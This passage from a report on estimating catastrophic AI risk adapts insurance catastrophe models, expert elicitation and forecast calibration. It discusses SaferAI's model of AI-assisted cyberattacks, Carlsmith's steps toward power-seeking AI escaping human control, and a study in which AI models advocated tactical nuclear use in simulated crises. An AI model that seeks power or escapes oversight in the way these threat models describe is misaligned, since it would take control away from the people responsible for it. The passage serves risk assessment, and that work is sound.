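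Cyber insurers have many more claims to work from, but most are small and recent, and attackers change their methods quickly. Insurers cope by selling one-year policies with a maximum payout. An insurer that puts the chance of a $10 million claim at between 0.5% and 3% expects to pay between $50,000 and $300,000 on average. It can charge $400,000 and revise the price the next year. American cyber premiums roughly doubled in 2021 after a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

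Annual repricing works for ordinary claims but not for an attack that hits thousands of customers at once. The NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017, by the White House's estimate. Some property insurers refused to pay, arguing that it was an act of war, and lost in court against the drug company Merck. From 2023, Lloyd's of London required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies.

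Policy limits, exclusions or government cover protect terrorism and cyber insurers from most of the losses in the worst event, so they can do business without agreeing on its probability. An AI developer can use some similar limits, such as a cap on how many agents have access to the same critical system. But a catastrophic risk report has to cover the losses that insurers exclude, and a developer needs to estimate those from scenarios and expert judgement.

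## Building a distribution from scenarios and expert judgement

Insurers that cover storms have a milder version of this problem. A coastal town may go a century without a direct hit from a hurricane, so its past claims are a poor guide to how much a hit would cost. Since the 1990s, insurers have relied on catastrophe models, which simulate possible storms as well as past ones.

### The insurer's catastrophe model

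A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of events. For hurricanes, modellers study where past storms formed, how they moved and how strong they became, and use those patterns to generate thousands of artificial storms, each with a yearly rate. For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed at every insured address. A damage function converts the wind speed into a loss, based on the building's age and construction. The model then applies deductibles and policy limits to find what the insurer would pay.

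Here is an invented catalogue of only five storms:

| Storm | Yearly rate | Loss to the insurer | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | $2 billion | 0.2% |
| B | 0.008 | $1 billion | 1.0% |
| C | 0.02 | $500 million | 3.0% |
| D | 0.07 | $100 million | 9.5% |
| E | 0.1 | $20 million | 18.1% |

To fill the last column, the modeller adds up the rates of all storms at least as costly and converts the total, r, into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−r). Storms A, B and C have a combined rate of 0.03, so the chance of losing $500 million or more is about 3%. Insurers call a chart of these chances an exceedance curve. The average yearly loss, $31 million, is much less useful by itself, because an insurer that held only that much would fail in any year with storm A, B, C or D, which is about one year in ten.

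The curve describes randomness and assumes the rates in the table are right. If the true rates could be anywhere between half and twice those rates, the yearly chance of losing $1 billion is between 0.5% and 2%, and a careful modeller draws a band around the whole curve to show this range.

Storm models use physics to calculate wind speeds, and engineering tests and past insurance claims to estimate damage. They estimate how often storms occur from the historical record, which has the least data on the strongest storms.

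Some of these parts have counterparts in AI. Epidemiologists can simulate how a known pathogen would spread, and companies know roughly what a week without their computers costs. Laboratories can measure how much a model helps a novice, or how often it misbehaves in a test. But these measurements cover only part of the path to a catastrophe. Lohn cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, and notes that nobody knows how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to them. Meteorologists can calculate the wind an offshore storm will produce at a building, but no comparable theory connects what an AI model can do with what people, or the model itself, will do.

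The American terrorism-insurance programme works around a similar gap by asking insurers to estimate the damage from an attack but not its likelihood. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the programme's questions. A car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a quantity of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. Insurers must estimate their losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers. An AI developer could commission similar damage estimates fairly soon, but to draw an exceedance curve it would also need estimates of how often each scenario would occur.

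### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a sensible place to start because attacks are common enough to provide some statistics. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine kinds of attack, using a scale of attackers from hobbyists (level 1) to the most capable states (level 5). For each attack, it compares the expected yearly damage without AI to the expected damage if criminals had full use of the best AI of late 2025.

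| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher (the largest rise) |
| 2 | Data theft using purchased passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
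| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

In each model, the yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If 200 groups each made 10 attempts a year, 5% succeeded and each success cost $1 million, the damage would be $100 million a year. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving between its computers, and multiplied together the chances of each step succeeding if the one before it had.

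They first used police and government data, security companies' reports and news coverage to estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The data are poor because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

The researchers next had to connect the factors to something developers already measure. They chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. An expert would then estimate, for example, the chance that criminals would get into a small company's network if they had an AI that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty. With estimates for several levels of difficulty, one can convert a new model's benchmark score into an estimate of damage.

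SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For each factor and each of five difficulty levels, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The scenario has ten factors, so a full set would be 50 answers per round. SaferAI left out factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. After the first round, superforecasters led a discussion of the disagreements, and the experts then privately gave a second set of answers. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

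For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by giving a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and having it answer as each of them. It used only one round because early trials suggested that a second didn't improve the answers. A human specialist then checked for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. It first fitted a curve to each expert's best guess and range. In each run, it then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values to estimate yearly damage.

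The simulation is necessary because multiplying the most likely values would give too low a figure. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI used a curve with a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the curve runs from 50 to 450 attackers and the most likely number is 100, the mean is 150. If attempts and damage are skewed in the same way as the number of attackers, and all three are independent, multiplying their most likely values gives less than a third of the correct mean.

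### What the cyber study found

AI raised the estimated mean damage in seven of the nine scenarios. At "saturation", where an AI can solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimates were higher still. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The two decreases probably don't mean that AI reduces the damage from attacks. The simulated experts reasoned that existing tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline. As with the insurer's storms, cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean, so the estimated damage could fall even if the simulated experts thought AI made almost no difference to a typical attack.

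The distributions widened in almost every scenario as AI capability increased. The human experts' upper tails also grew heavier, which is reasonable given that nobody had yet seen an AI that could solve everything in the benchmarks. The mean of their total risk distribution was above the 75th percentile. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. They were generally less uncertain than the human experts, especially about the most capable systems, for which there was the least evidence.

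On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the model multiplies the estimates. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. In some comparisons, the increase in total risk based on the humans' estimates was more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a developer could greatly lower its published risk by replacing people with a language model, without changing its safeguards.

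The human answers had problems too. One expert, who apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline, gave a value one third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. However, an expert who disagrees with the group and gives a narrow range may still be right.

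Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results may help with comparisons, such as which defences to fund first. The results are already dated even for that purpose, since the "state of the art" was an AI that solved 55% of Cybench and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The models also hold defences fixed while attackers improve, and assume that criminals can get around any safeguards on the AI. A developer wanting to show the benefit of its safeguards would need to add a factor for the chance that they fail.

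SaferAI's distribution also differs from the insurer's model in that it describes doubt about the *average* yearly damage, while an exceedance curve gives the chance that the damage in one year will pass a certain level. Suppose everyone agrees that an attack costing $100 billion happens once a century on average. Nobody would then doubt that the average damage is $1 billion a year, so a range for the average would have no width, even though the damage is zero in most years and $100 billion in a few. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives as an example of a useful result that "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". A reader could easily mistake this for a 90% chance of losing more than $1 billion next year. The cyber study acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer the exceedance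 figure and that extreme losses need a separate model.

### Asking about the total instead

This work is worthwhile only if it improves on simply showing experts the AI system and asking how much damage it will cause. One critic made this point to SaferAI after publication. An expert who has used an AI system knows far more about it than two benchmark scores can convey. Experts can also consider reactions that the four factors leave out. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will join in. If companies are losing a lot of money, they will spend more on defence, and governments may intervene. A model that multiplies fixed factors misses these reactions, however carefully experts estimate each factor.

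SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and cited research from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved estimates. It also worried that experts answering one broad question may each imagine a different attack. The critic was not persuaded by the argument that narrow questions produce more agreement. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total, the critic argued, they must disagree about how to combine the factors, and the organisers hide that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves.

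Unlike a single total, the breakdown suggests where to intervene. SaferAI follows the example of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. American regulators withdrew their support for some of the study's findings in 1979, but it had correctly identified small faults as a main source of risk when regulators were worried about giant pipe breaks. The accident at Three Mile Island later that year started with small faults. A developer can therefore have good reason to build a detailed model even if its total is no better than a guess.

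Each method can also be used to check the other, and SaferAI would like to use both. If multiplying the factors gives $2 billion a year but the same experts expect $10 billion when asked directly, either the model leaves something out or the experts are overreacting. The experts' explanations should help show which.

### Carlsmith's chain of steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the best-known breakdown of the risk that AI escapes human control altogether. It treats an existential catastrophe by 2070 as the last of six steps and gives a probability for each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith used numbers rather than phrases such as "significant risk" to communicate a best guess and make disagreements more productive.

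Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a 2022 contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk. Bates surveyed 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a popular subject, using a modified version of Carlsmith's steps. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that advanced AI would exist and set no deadline. It asked separately about people ordering an AI to cause a catastrophe, so that the total would cover only AI that was out of control.

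| Step, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Survey average | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI agents are feasible by 2070 | 65% | assumed | assumed |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the catastrophe | not asked | 62.5% | 69.3% |
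| Systems get the opportunity to do great damage (for Carlsmith, they also seek power in harmful ways) | 65% | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power permanently | 40% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the steps** | **5%** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| Direct answer about the total | – | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Bates could not find revised figures for the separate steps, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

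The survey included a kind of cross-check that SaferAI has yet to make, asking people for the total probability directly as well as for the probability of each step. Both groups gave a total higher than the product of their answers to the steps. Carlsmith anticipated two possible reasons. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so longer chains tend to produce lower totals. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't get a total above 53% from six steps, or above 28% from twelve. A catastrophe might also happen even if one of the steps is false, so Carlsmith treated the product as a lower bound.

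### From single numbers to a distribution

Bates objected mainly that multiplying averages ignores how uncertain each step is. Bates instead borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the apparent absence of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first step, another's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplies them to get one possible value of the risk. Bates did this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more.

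Bates's headline figure was 1.6%. The Future Fund's own estimate was 15%, and the Fund had said that moving its estimate below 3% would count as a major change. Bates's figure is the geometric mean of odds across 5,000 results. To calculate it, one converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies all the odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the result back into a probability. One low value can greatly reduce this kind of average. The ordinary mean of the same results was about 9.7%.

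Several critics argued that someone who wanted to bet on the outcome, or spend money to prevent it, should use 9.7%. By Kaplan and Garrick's result, they were right if the 5,000 values are possible levels of the risk. A geometric mean is more defensible for pooling forecasts from people judging the same question, and Bates's simulation mixed the two situations. Bates said that any single average would mislead, and didn't insist on 1.6%. Bates advised spending more to find out whether the risk is low or high, since the best policy in either case may differ from the best policy for a middling risk.

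The mean fell from 18.7% to 9.7% because of how the survey answers were averaged, not because of the simulation. Bates had calculated the survey averages in the table as geometric means of odds. Multiplying the ordinary means of the same answers gives 9.7% without a simulation, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the steps are independent. The simulation showed the shape of the distribution, and in particular how often the risk came out very low.

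The survey had weaknesses that more simulation could not fix. The respondents were volunteers from communities that worry about AI, and some interpreted the questions differently. The headline estimate also depended heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Why dependence between steps matters

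A more serious problem is that the simulation mixed answers from different people. Someone who expects AI to be easy to align may also expect it to be easy to stop, for the same reasons. Combining one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about control treats these opinions as unrelated.

In a smaller example, a catastrophe requires three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the three probabilities are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations. One has three high values and gives a risk of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. Three combinations give 8.1%, three give 0.9% and one gives 0.1%. If the probabilities are always all high or all low, perhaps because they all depend on how easy AI is to control, the only possible risks are 72.9% and 0.1%.

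| | Independent steps | Steps that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Chance that the risk is below 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the risk is 72.9% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 90% range | 0.1% to 72.9% | 0.1% to 72.9% |
| Geometric mean | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The mean almost triples, but the 90% range stays the same. So does the geometric mean, which is another reason not to rely on it here. Two forecasters could agree on every step and publish identical ranges while one thinks a catastrophe is almost three times as likely as the other does. Forecasters who build a range from steps should therefore publish their assumptions about dependence as well as the mean. If they can't estimate the dependence well, they can give the results for both extremes.

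Bates's data show the same pattern. When each respondent's own answers stay together, the mean rises from 9.7% to about 17.3%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation but thought the correlations in the survey were too weak to overturn the main conclusion. That is fair for the claim that low values are common, but much less convincing for the mean, which nearly doubles.

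Carlsmith's method can handle dependence without simulation, as long as people condition each answer on the earlier steps. In the example with steps that move together, the first step has a 50% probability. If it happens, the high values become more likely, so the second step has a probability of 82%. If that happens too, the third has a probability of 89%. Multiplying these gives 36.5%, the correct mean. A forecaster who answers "50%" all three times gets 12.5%, because they forgot to update on the earlier steps. This mistake is easy to make in a survey, where the questions look separate.

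SaferAI's simulation avoids part of the problem by taking all the factors in a draw from the same expert, so a generally pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. But it draws each factor independently within that expert's ranges, so it misses any link the expert might see between them, such as the number of attackers and their success rate both being high or both being low. Including these correlations would require experts to estimate them, and SaferAI doubted that the answers would be good enough to justify the extra work.

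Dependence can also lower the risk if the modeller arranges the steps differently. Suppose that avoiding a catastrophe requires three things to go right, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The mean risk is 87.5% if the probabilities are independent and 63.5% if they move together. Several of Bates's critics thought that AI risk looks more like this than like Carlsmith's chain, since even if one company contains its AI, nobody may contain the next one. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a different model, in which humanity has several layers of protection, and criticises "linear" models of this kind. It argues that someone with no opinion about the individual layers should arrive at a higher probability of doom than first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another.

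Bates tried merging some of Carlsmith's steps, which made very low risks less common but did not change the general pattern. Bates still assumed that every remaining step must happen for a catastrophe to occur. Like Wilkie's standard band, a 90% range from such a chain leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure.

### Adding scenarios that nobody has thought of

A catalogue of events can also be incomplete. SaferAI favoured attacks with a history and admits that its approach would not work for a new kind of attack, for which the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero. Carpenter and colleagues regard unimagined events as the main difficulty with AI risk, because people can't estimate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of. They also warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record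 is the worst that can happen.

Their remedy, "dark speculation", has one group invent catastrophes and another price them. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or part of a government, writes a detailed story in the style of the Atlanta question. One example has a terrorist use AI to help make a nerve agent and spread it through twenty New York subway cars, in which 5,000 people travel before the system shuts down. Insurance underwriters, or others with experience of pricing risks, then estimate the story's probability over a given period and the loss if it happens. They revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and then writes another story.

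The calculation is similar to the one for the hurricane catalogue. If catastrophes of some kind happen at a rate λ per year, and a share s of them cost more than a given amount, the yearly chance of at least one loss above that amount is 1 − e^(−λs). The underwriters supply λ and the distribution of losses for each kind of catastrophe. The rates for different kinds can then be added, as long as no event is counted twice.

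Keeping the two groups apart makes sense because details make a story more convincing but less probable. A nerve-agent attack on a subway must be at least as likely as one on a winter morning in Brooklyn by a person in gloves, though the second is easier to picture. A writer who has spent a month on the Brooklyn version is not the best person to estimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues find that a mathematical model of the process supports keeping the groups independent, and they expect detailed stories to help underwriters judge causes and possible countermeasures. SaferAI's procedure separates the groups less, since the specialists who reviewed its baseline models saw the finished numbers before making their own estimates. According to the cyber study, this may have drawn their estimates towards those numbers.

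Underwriters still need to know which events a scenario covers before they can price it. The exact bombing in the Atlanta question, at that corner and that minute, has a probability of practically zero. In a hurricane catalogue, each artificial storm represents a group of similar storms, and its rate is the rate for the group. An AI scenario should also represent a defined group of events. If one underwriter prices "a nerve-agent attack on this subway" and another prices "any chemical attack that uses AI", their answers may differ a thousandfold even if they agree on how likely each kind of attack is.

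New scenarios should not always increase the total risk estimate. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk from the scenarios in its catalogue at 1% and, following Kaplan and Garrick, adds an allowance of 0.5% for anything it hasn't thought of. Its writers then produce ten new scenarios, and the underwriters estimate the risk from each at 0.02% a year. If the allowance was meant to cover surprises of this sort, the developer should reduce it by 0.2 percentage points and leave the total at 1.5%. If the scenarios reveal a type of danger it had overlooked, the total should rise to 1.7% or more. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a vague fear may look less likely once somebody has to write down every step.

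It is hard to know when to stop adding stories. If the first ten add a full percentage point to the risk and the next ten add almost nothing, the catalogue may be nearly complete, or the writers may have run out of ideas. Bringing in new writers would help show which. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that AI systems could assist, and a language model could produce stories faster than a committee. But if the same model also played the underwriters, it would be assessing its own stories and might overlook the same possibilities in both roles.

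## How often past ranges contained the outcome

Nobody can check a range for the probability of an AI catastrophe against the event, because the event will either happen or not. But actuaries, central banks and expert panels have given many ranges for quantities that were later measured, such as inflation, and their record shows how often the outcome fell outside the range, and why.

### Coverage, width and scores

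Coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated ranges, takes many ranges to measure well. If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time in the long run, there is still about a 7% chance that they will contain seven or fewer of ten outcomes. If they contain the outcome only 70% of the time, there is a 15% chance that they will contain nine or more of ten.

Coverage is also easy to fake. A forecaster can reach exactly 90% by giving nine enormous ranges and one that is sure to miss, without being informative. A fair test therefore also has to reward narrow ranges. The usual scoring rule for a 90% range adds its width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. Suppose one economist predicts inflation between 1% and 4% and another predicts between 2% and 3%. If inflation is 2.5%, they score 3 and 1. If it is 3.2%,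 the first still scores 3, but the second scores 1 plus 20 × 0.2, or 5.

Because the factor is 20, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the 90% range they believe. Raising the top of a range by one point always adds one point to the penalty, and it removes 20 points whenever the outcome is well above the range. The two effects balance when the chance of such an outcome is one in 20, which is the chance a 90% range should leave above its top.

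Counting how often past ranges contained the outcome doesn't work for a range around the probability of one event. A single probability can be scored by its squared error, but if no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 1% will score better than one who said 20%, regardless of who had the better reasons. Pooling many events helps only a little. If a forecaster gives "1% to 20%" for each of a hundred unrelated dangers, anything from one to 20 of them could happen and still fit the forecast.

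### Wilkie's inflation band after 1995

Wilkie revised his investment model in 1995. The new inflation equation had a mean of 4.7%, a carry-over of 0.58 and a typical shock of 4.25 percentage points. Wilkie, Şahin and colleagues (2011), in *Yet More on a Stochastic Economic Model*, compared its predictions with actual inflation from 1995 to 2009. For each year, they divided the difference between actual and predicted inflation by the size of a typical shock. The squares of these standardised errors should average about one, so the fifteen squares should have totalled about 15, but they totalled 3.27.

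If the equation were right, the chance of a total as low as 3.27 would be less than one in a thousand. The real shocks were less than half as large as the model's, so its range was much too wide. Counting how many outcomes fell inside the range would not have revealed this. A total of 3.27 means that at most one of the fifteen errors was large enough to fall outside a 90% range, and 90% ranges of the right width would often contain 14 or 15 of 15 outcomes.

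The data behind the equation included the inflation of the 1970s. Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992 and gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, and prices then rose slowly and steadily. By 2009 the equation's range looked far too wide, and an actuary might reasonably have halved the assumed shock. But retail prices rose by 11.8% in the year to June 2022, after 3.9% the year before. Under the 1995 equation, that is an error of about 1.6 standard deviations, just inside the 90% range. With the shock halved, the chance of a rise at least that large would have been about 1 in 1,900.

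Wilkie, Şahin and colleagues also found that the errors in many of the model's series had fatter tails than the bell curve they had assumed. A bell curve fitted to such errors tends to be too wide for ordinary years and too narrow for extreme ones.

In *A Review of Wilkie's Stochastic Asset Model* (1997), Paul Huber found that the model's parameters were not stable from one period to another, and that some of the links between its series depended on a few unusual years. He also objected that Wilkie had used the same data to choose the equations and to test them. Wilkie had told Geoghegan and colleagues that he left out some parameters that passed a statistical test because they had no economic rationale, and moved others in a direction that had one. This was a sensible way to build a model, but it makes a good fit to the old data weak evidence for the model, so only the years after 1994 could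 really test the 1995 version.

### Reserves that were too small

Insurers lose little from an inflation band that is too wide but a great deal from a reserve that is too small, as they did with the pension guarantees described earlier. In their 2003 study, Wilkie and colleagues worked out how an actuary who had used the 1984 model from the start would have fared. One example is a policy sold at the beginning of 1985 to a 48-year-old man, who would reach 65 at the beginning of 2002.

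| Guarantee on the 17-year policy | Per £100 invested in the fund |
|---|---|
| Reserve meant to suffice in 99% of futures | £13.56 |
| Reserve meant to suffice in 99.9% of futures | £22.64 |
| Cost in 2002 with the death rates assumed in 1985 | £13.00 |
| Cost in 2002 with death rates projected from 1991–94 | £29.61 |

Long-term interest rates fell from 9.9% to 5.0% over those years, which made pensions much more expensive. The fall in rates alone would have used up nearly all of the 99% reserve, but pensioners were also living longer than actuaries had projected. Together, the two changes raised the cost of the guarantee above the model's 1-in-1,000 level.

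The simulation used a fixed forecast of death rates, so it had no futures in which both went wrong. Actuaries had underestimated how fast people's lives were lengthening in three projections in a row. By 1982, death rates among men with insurers' pensions were about 9% below those projected from 1967–70 data. By 1994 they were 21% below the projection based on 1979–82, and by 1998 they were 14% below the one based on 1991–94.

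The 99% reserve for a portfolio of 31 such policies, maturing one a year, was £12.43 per £100 in 1985. By 2002, changes in interest rates alone would have raised it to £18.56. With newer death rates and the 1995 model, it was £38.22, and the policies that had already matured had cost another £5.47.

Revising the reserve every year did not keep it large enough. For a ten-year policy, the 99% reserve began at £7.84 and fell to zero from 1991 to 1993, because interest rates had been high and the maturity date was near. Then yields dropped to 6.5%, and at the start of 1994 the insurer would have needed £7.87. A year earlier, even the 99.9% reserve had been only £1.87. Yields recovered during 1994, and in the end the guarantee cost nothing. An insurer that had kept the original reserve would have been almost fully covered throughout.

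Wilkie and colleagues suggested three reasons why the model had underestimated the fall in interest rates. One of its equations used three previous years of data, which improved the fit to the past but seemed to make later forecasts worse. Extreme changes in rates were also more common than a bell curve implies. And the model always pulled long-term yields back towards a fixed mean, 8.5% in the 1984 version and 7.75% in the 1995 one, so the further yields fell below it, the more they tended to rise in its simulations. McLean had objected to the fixed mean in 1984. By 2003 Wilkie and colleagues would have preferred to assume average inflation of 2.5% or 3%, which would have required even larger reserves.

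### The Bank of England's fan charts

Central banks have tested probability bands in public. The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart in 1996. The fan is darkest near the most likely path and covers 90% of the probability. The Bank based the fan's width mainly on its past forecast errors. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then adjusted the width and tilt by judgement.

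The early record of the Bank of England's inflation fan charts resembles Wilkie's. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis found that the first years of one-year-ahead charts were too wide, because inflation had been so steady. But in February 2022 the Bank expected inflation to peak at a little over 7% that spring, and it later reached 11.1%. An Economics Observatory article compares that month's fan chart with the outcome.

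Overall, however, the inflation fans were relatively well calibrated and the fans for economic growth less so, according to *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025). In the same paper, quantile regressions, which estimate each percentile directly from current conditions such as oil prices and credit, did better than the fans in some respects, especially in the tails.

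Ranges with good coverage can still miss badly, because a 90% range should miss about one time in ten. A bank that publishes a hundred quarterly forecasts may miss ten times, all within the same three years. Forecasts made in successive quarters for the end of 2022 would all have missed for the same reason, so ten misses may amount to a single surprise. Ten misses in a row during a crisis are much worse for anyone who relies on the range than ten scattered over 25 years, although coverage is 90% in both cases.

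In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report recommended that the Bank drop the fan charts and publish alternative scenarios, such as what would happen if energy prices stayed high. He thought the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", told readers little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and received little public attention. None of these criticisms was that inflation had fallen outside the fan too often.

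According to Robinson, in *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, Bernanke also wanted the Bank's main model to stop assuming that people's long-term inflation expectations always stay anchored at the 2% target. Like Wilkie's fixed mean, this assumption leads a forecaster to expect every disturbance to fade.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of the review's recommendations. King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review* describes outside economists' qualified support for scenarios and mixed feelings about the end of the fan chart. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) also lists the chart's retirement among the main subjects of debate.

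In April 2026 the Bank went further and published no central forecast. Reuters (2026) reported that uncertainty caused by the Iran war had led it to forecast three scenarios instead. In the mildest, energy prices follow the path that futures markets imply, households cut their spending, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. Alan Taylor, a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, said in a speech that the Bank had gone without a central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, after the outbreak of Covid (Taylor, in *Central reservations*).

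Scenarios show readers how things could go wrong, which a fan chart does not. But unless the Bank says how likely each scenario is, nobody can test them for coverage. If inflation peaks at 5%, the Bank can say that none of its three scenarios was a prediction. An AI developer that published scenarios without probabilities could answer criticism the same way.

### Experts' ranges

People who set ranges by their own judgement, without the data that actuaries and central banks have, usually make them too narrow, often by a lot. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) studied ten years of surveys in which chief financial officers of American companies gave 80% ranges for the next year's stock market return. The actual return fell inside only 36% of them. *Managing Overconfidence* (Russo and Schoemaker, 1992) asked managers in several industries for 90% ranges on questions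 about their own business. In most groups, between 40% and 60% of the correct answers fell outside the ranges, when only 10% should have.

If errors follow a bell curve, someone whose 90% ranges contain only half of the outcomes needs to make them about 2.4 times as wide. Suppose an AI forecaster whose ranges are too narrow by that much gives a 90% range of 1% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe. Widening it by the same factor on a logarithmic scale gives 0.2% to 52%. Nobody knows whether this correction is right for probabilities of catastrophe, because no one can measure how often such ranges are correct. But there is no particular reason to think people judge an unprecedented risk better than they judge their own industry.

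The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that measures each expert's overconfidence before using the expert's answers. Alongside the real questions, experts answer about ten "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four zones, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how often the truth fell into each zone. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would get counts at least that far from those percentages.

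| True answers among ten seed questions | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th percentile and the median | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95th percentile | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |

Cooke weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. Even if the second expert's narrowness measure is twice as high, the first gets more than 200 times the weight. Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight.

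In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies with 320 experts. More than two-thirds of the experts scored below 0.05, a conventional threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert is well calibrated. Colson and Cooke also weighted the experts by their performance on some of the seed questions and tested those weights on the rest. The weighted combination beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. The statistician Robert Clemen had earlier doubted that weighting would keep its advantage in this kind of test. A remaining concern is that most of the weight often goes to one or two experts, based on their answers to ten questions.

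SaferAI's cyber study gave its experts equal weight. A developer could instead weight its experts with Cooke's method, by asking them to predict next quarter's benchmark results or the number of incidents that a planned review of old logs will find. The weights would help only if experts who answer such questions well also judge catastrophic risk well, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

### Forecasts of AI progress

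The evidence comes from the 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates appear earlier in this report. Its organisers also asked many short-term questions, partly to find out whether the most accurate forecasters would agree about the long-term risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four about what AI systems could do.

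| Result that AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
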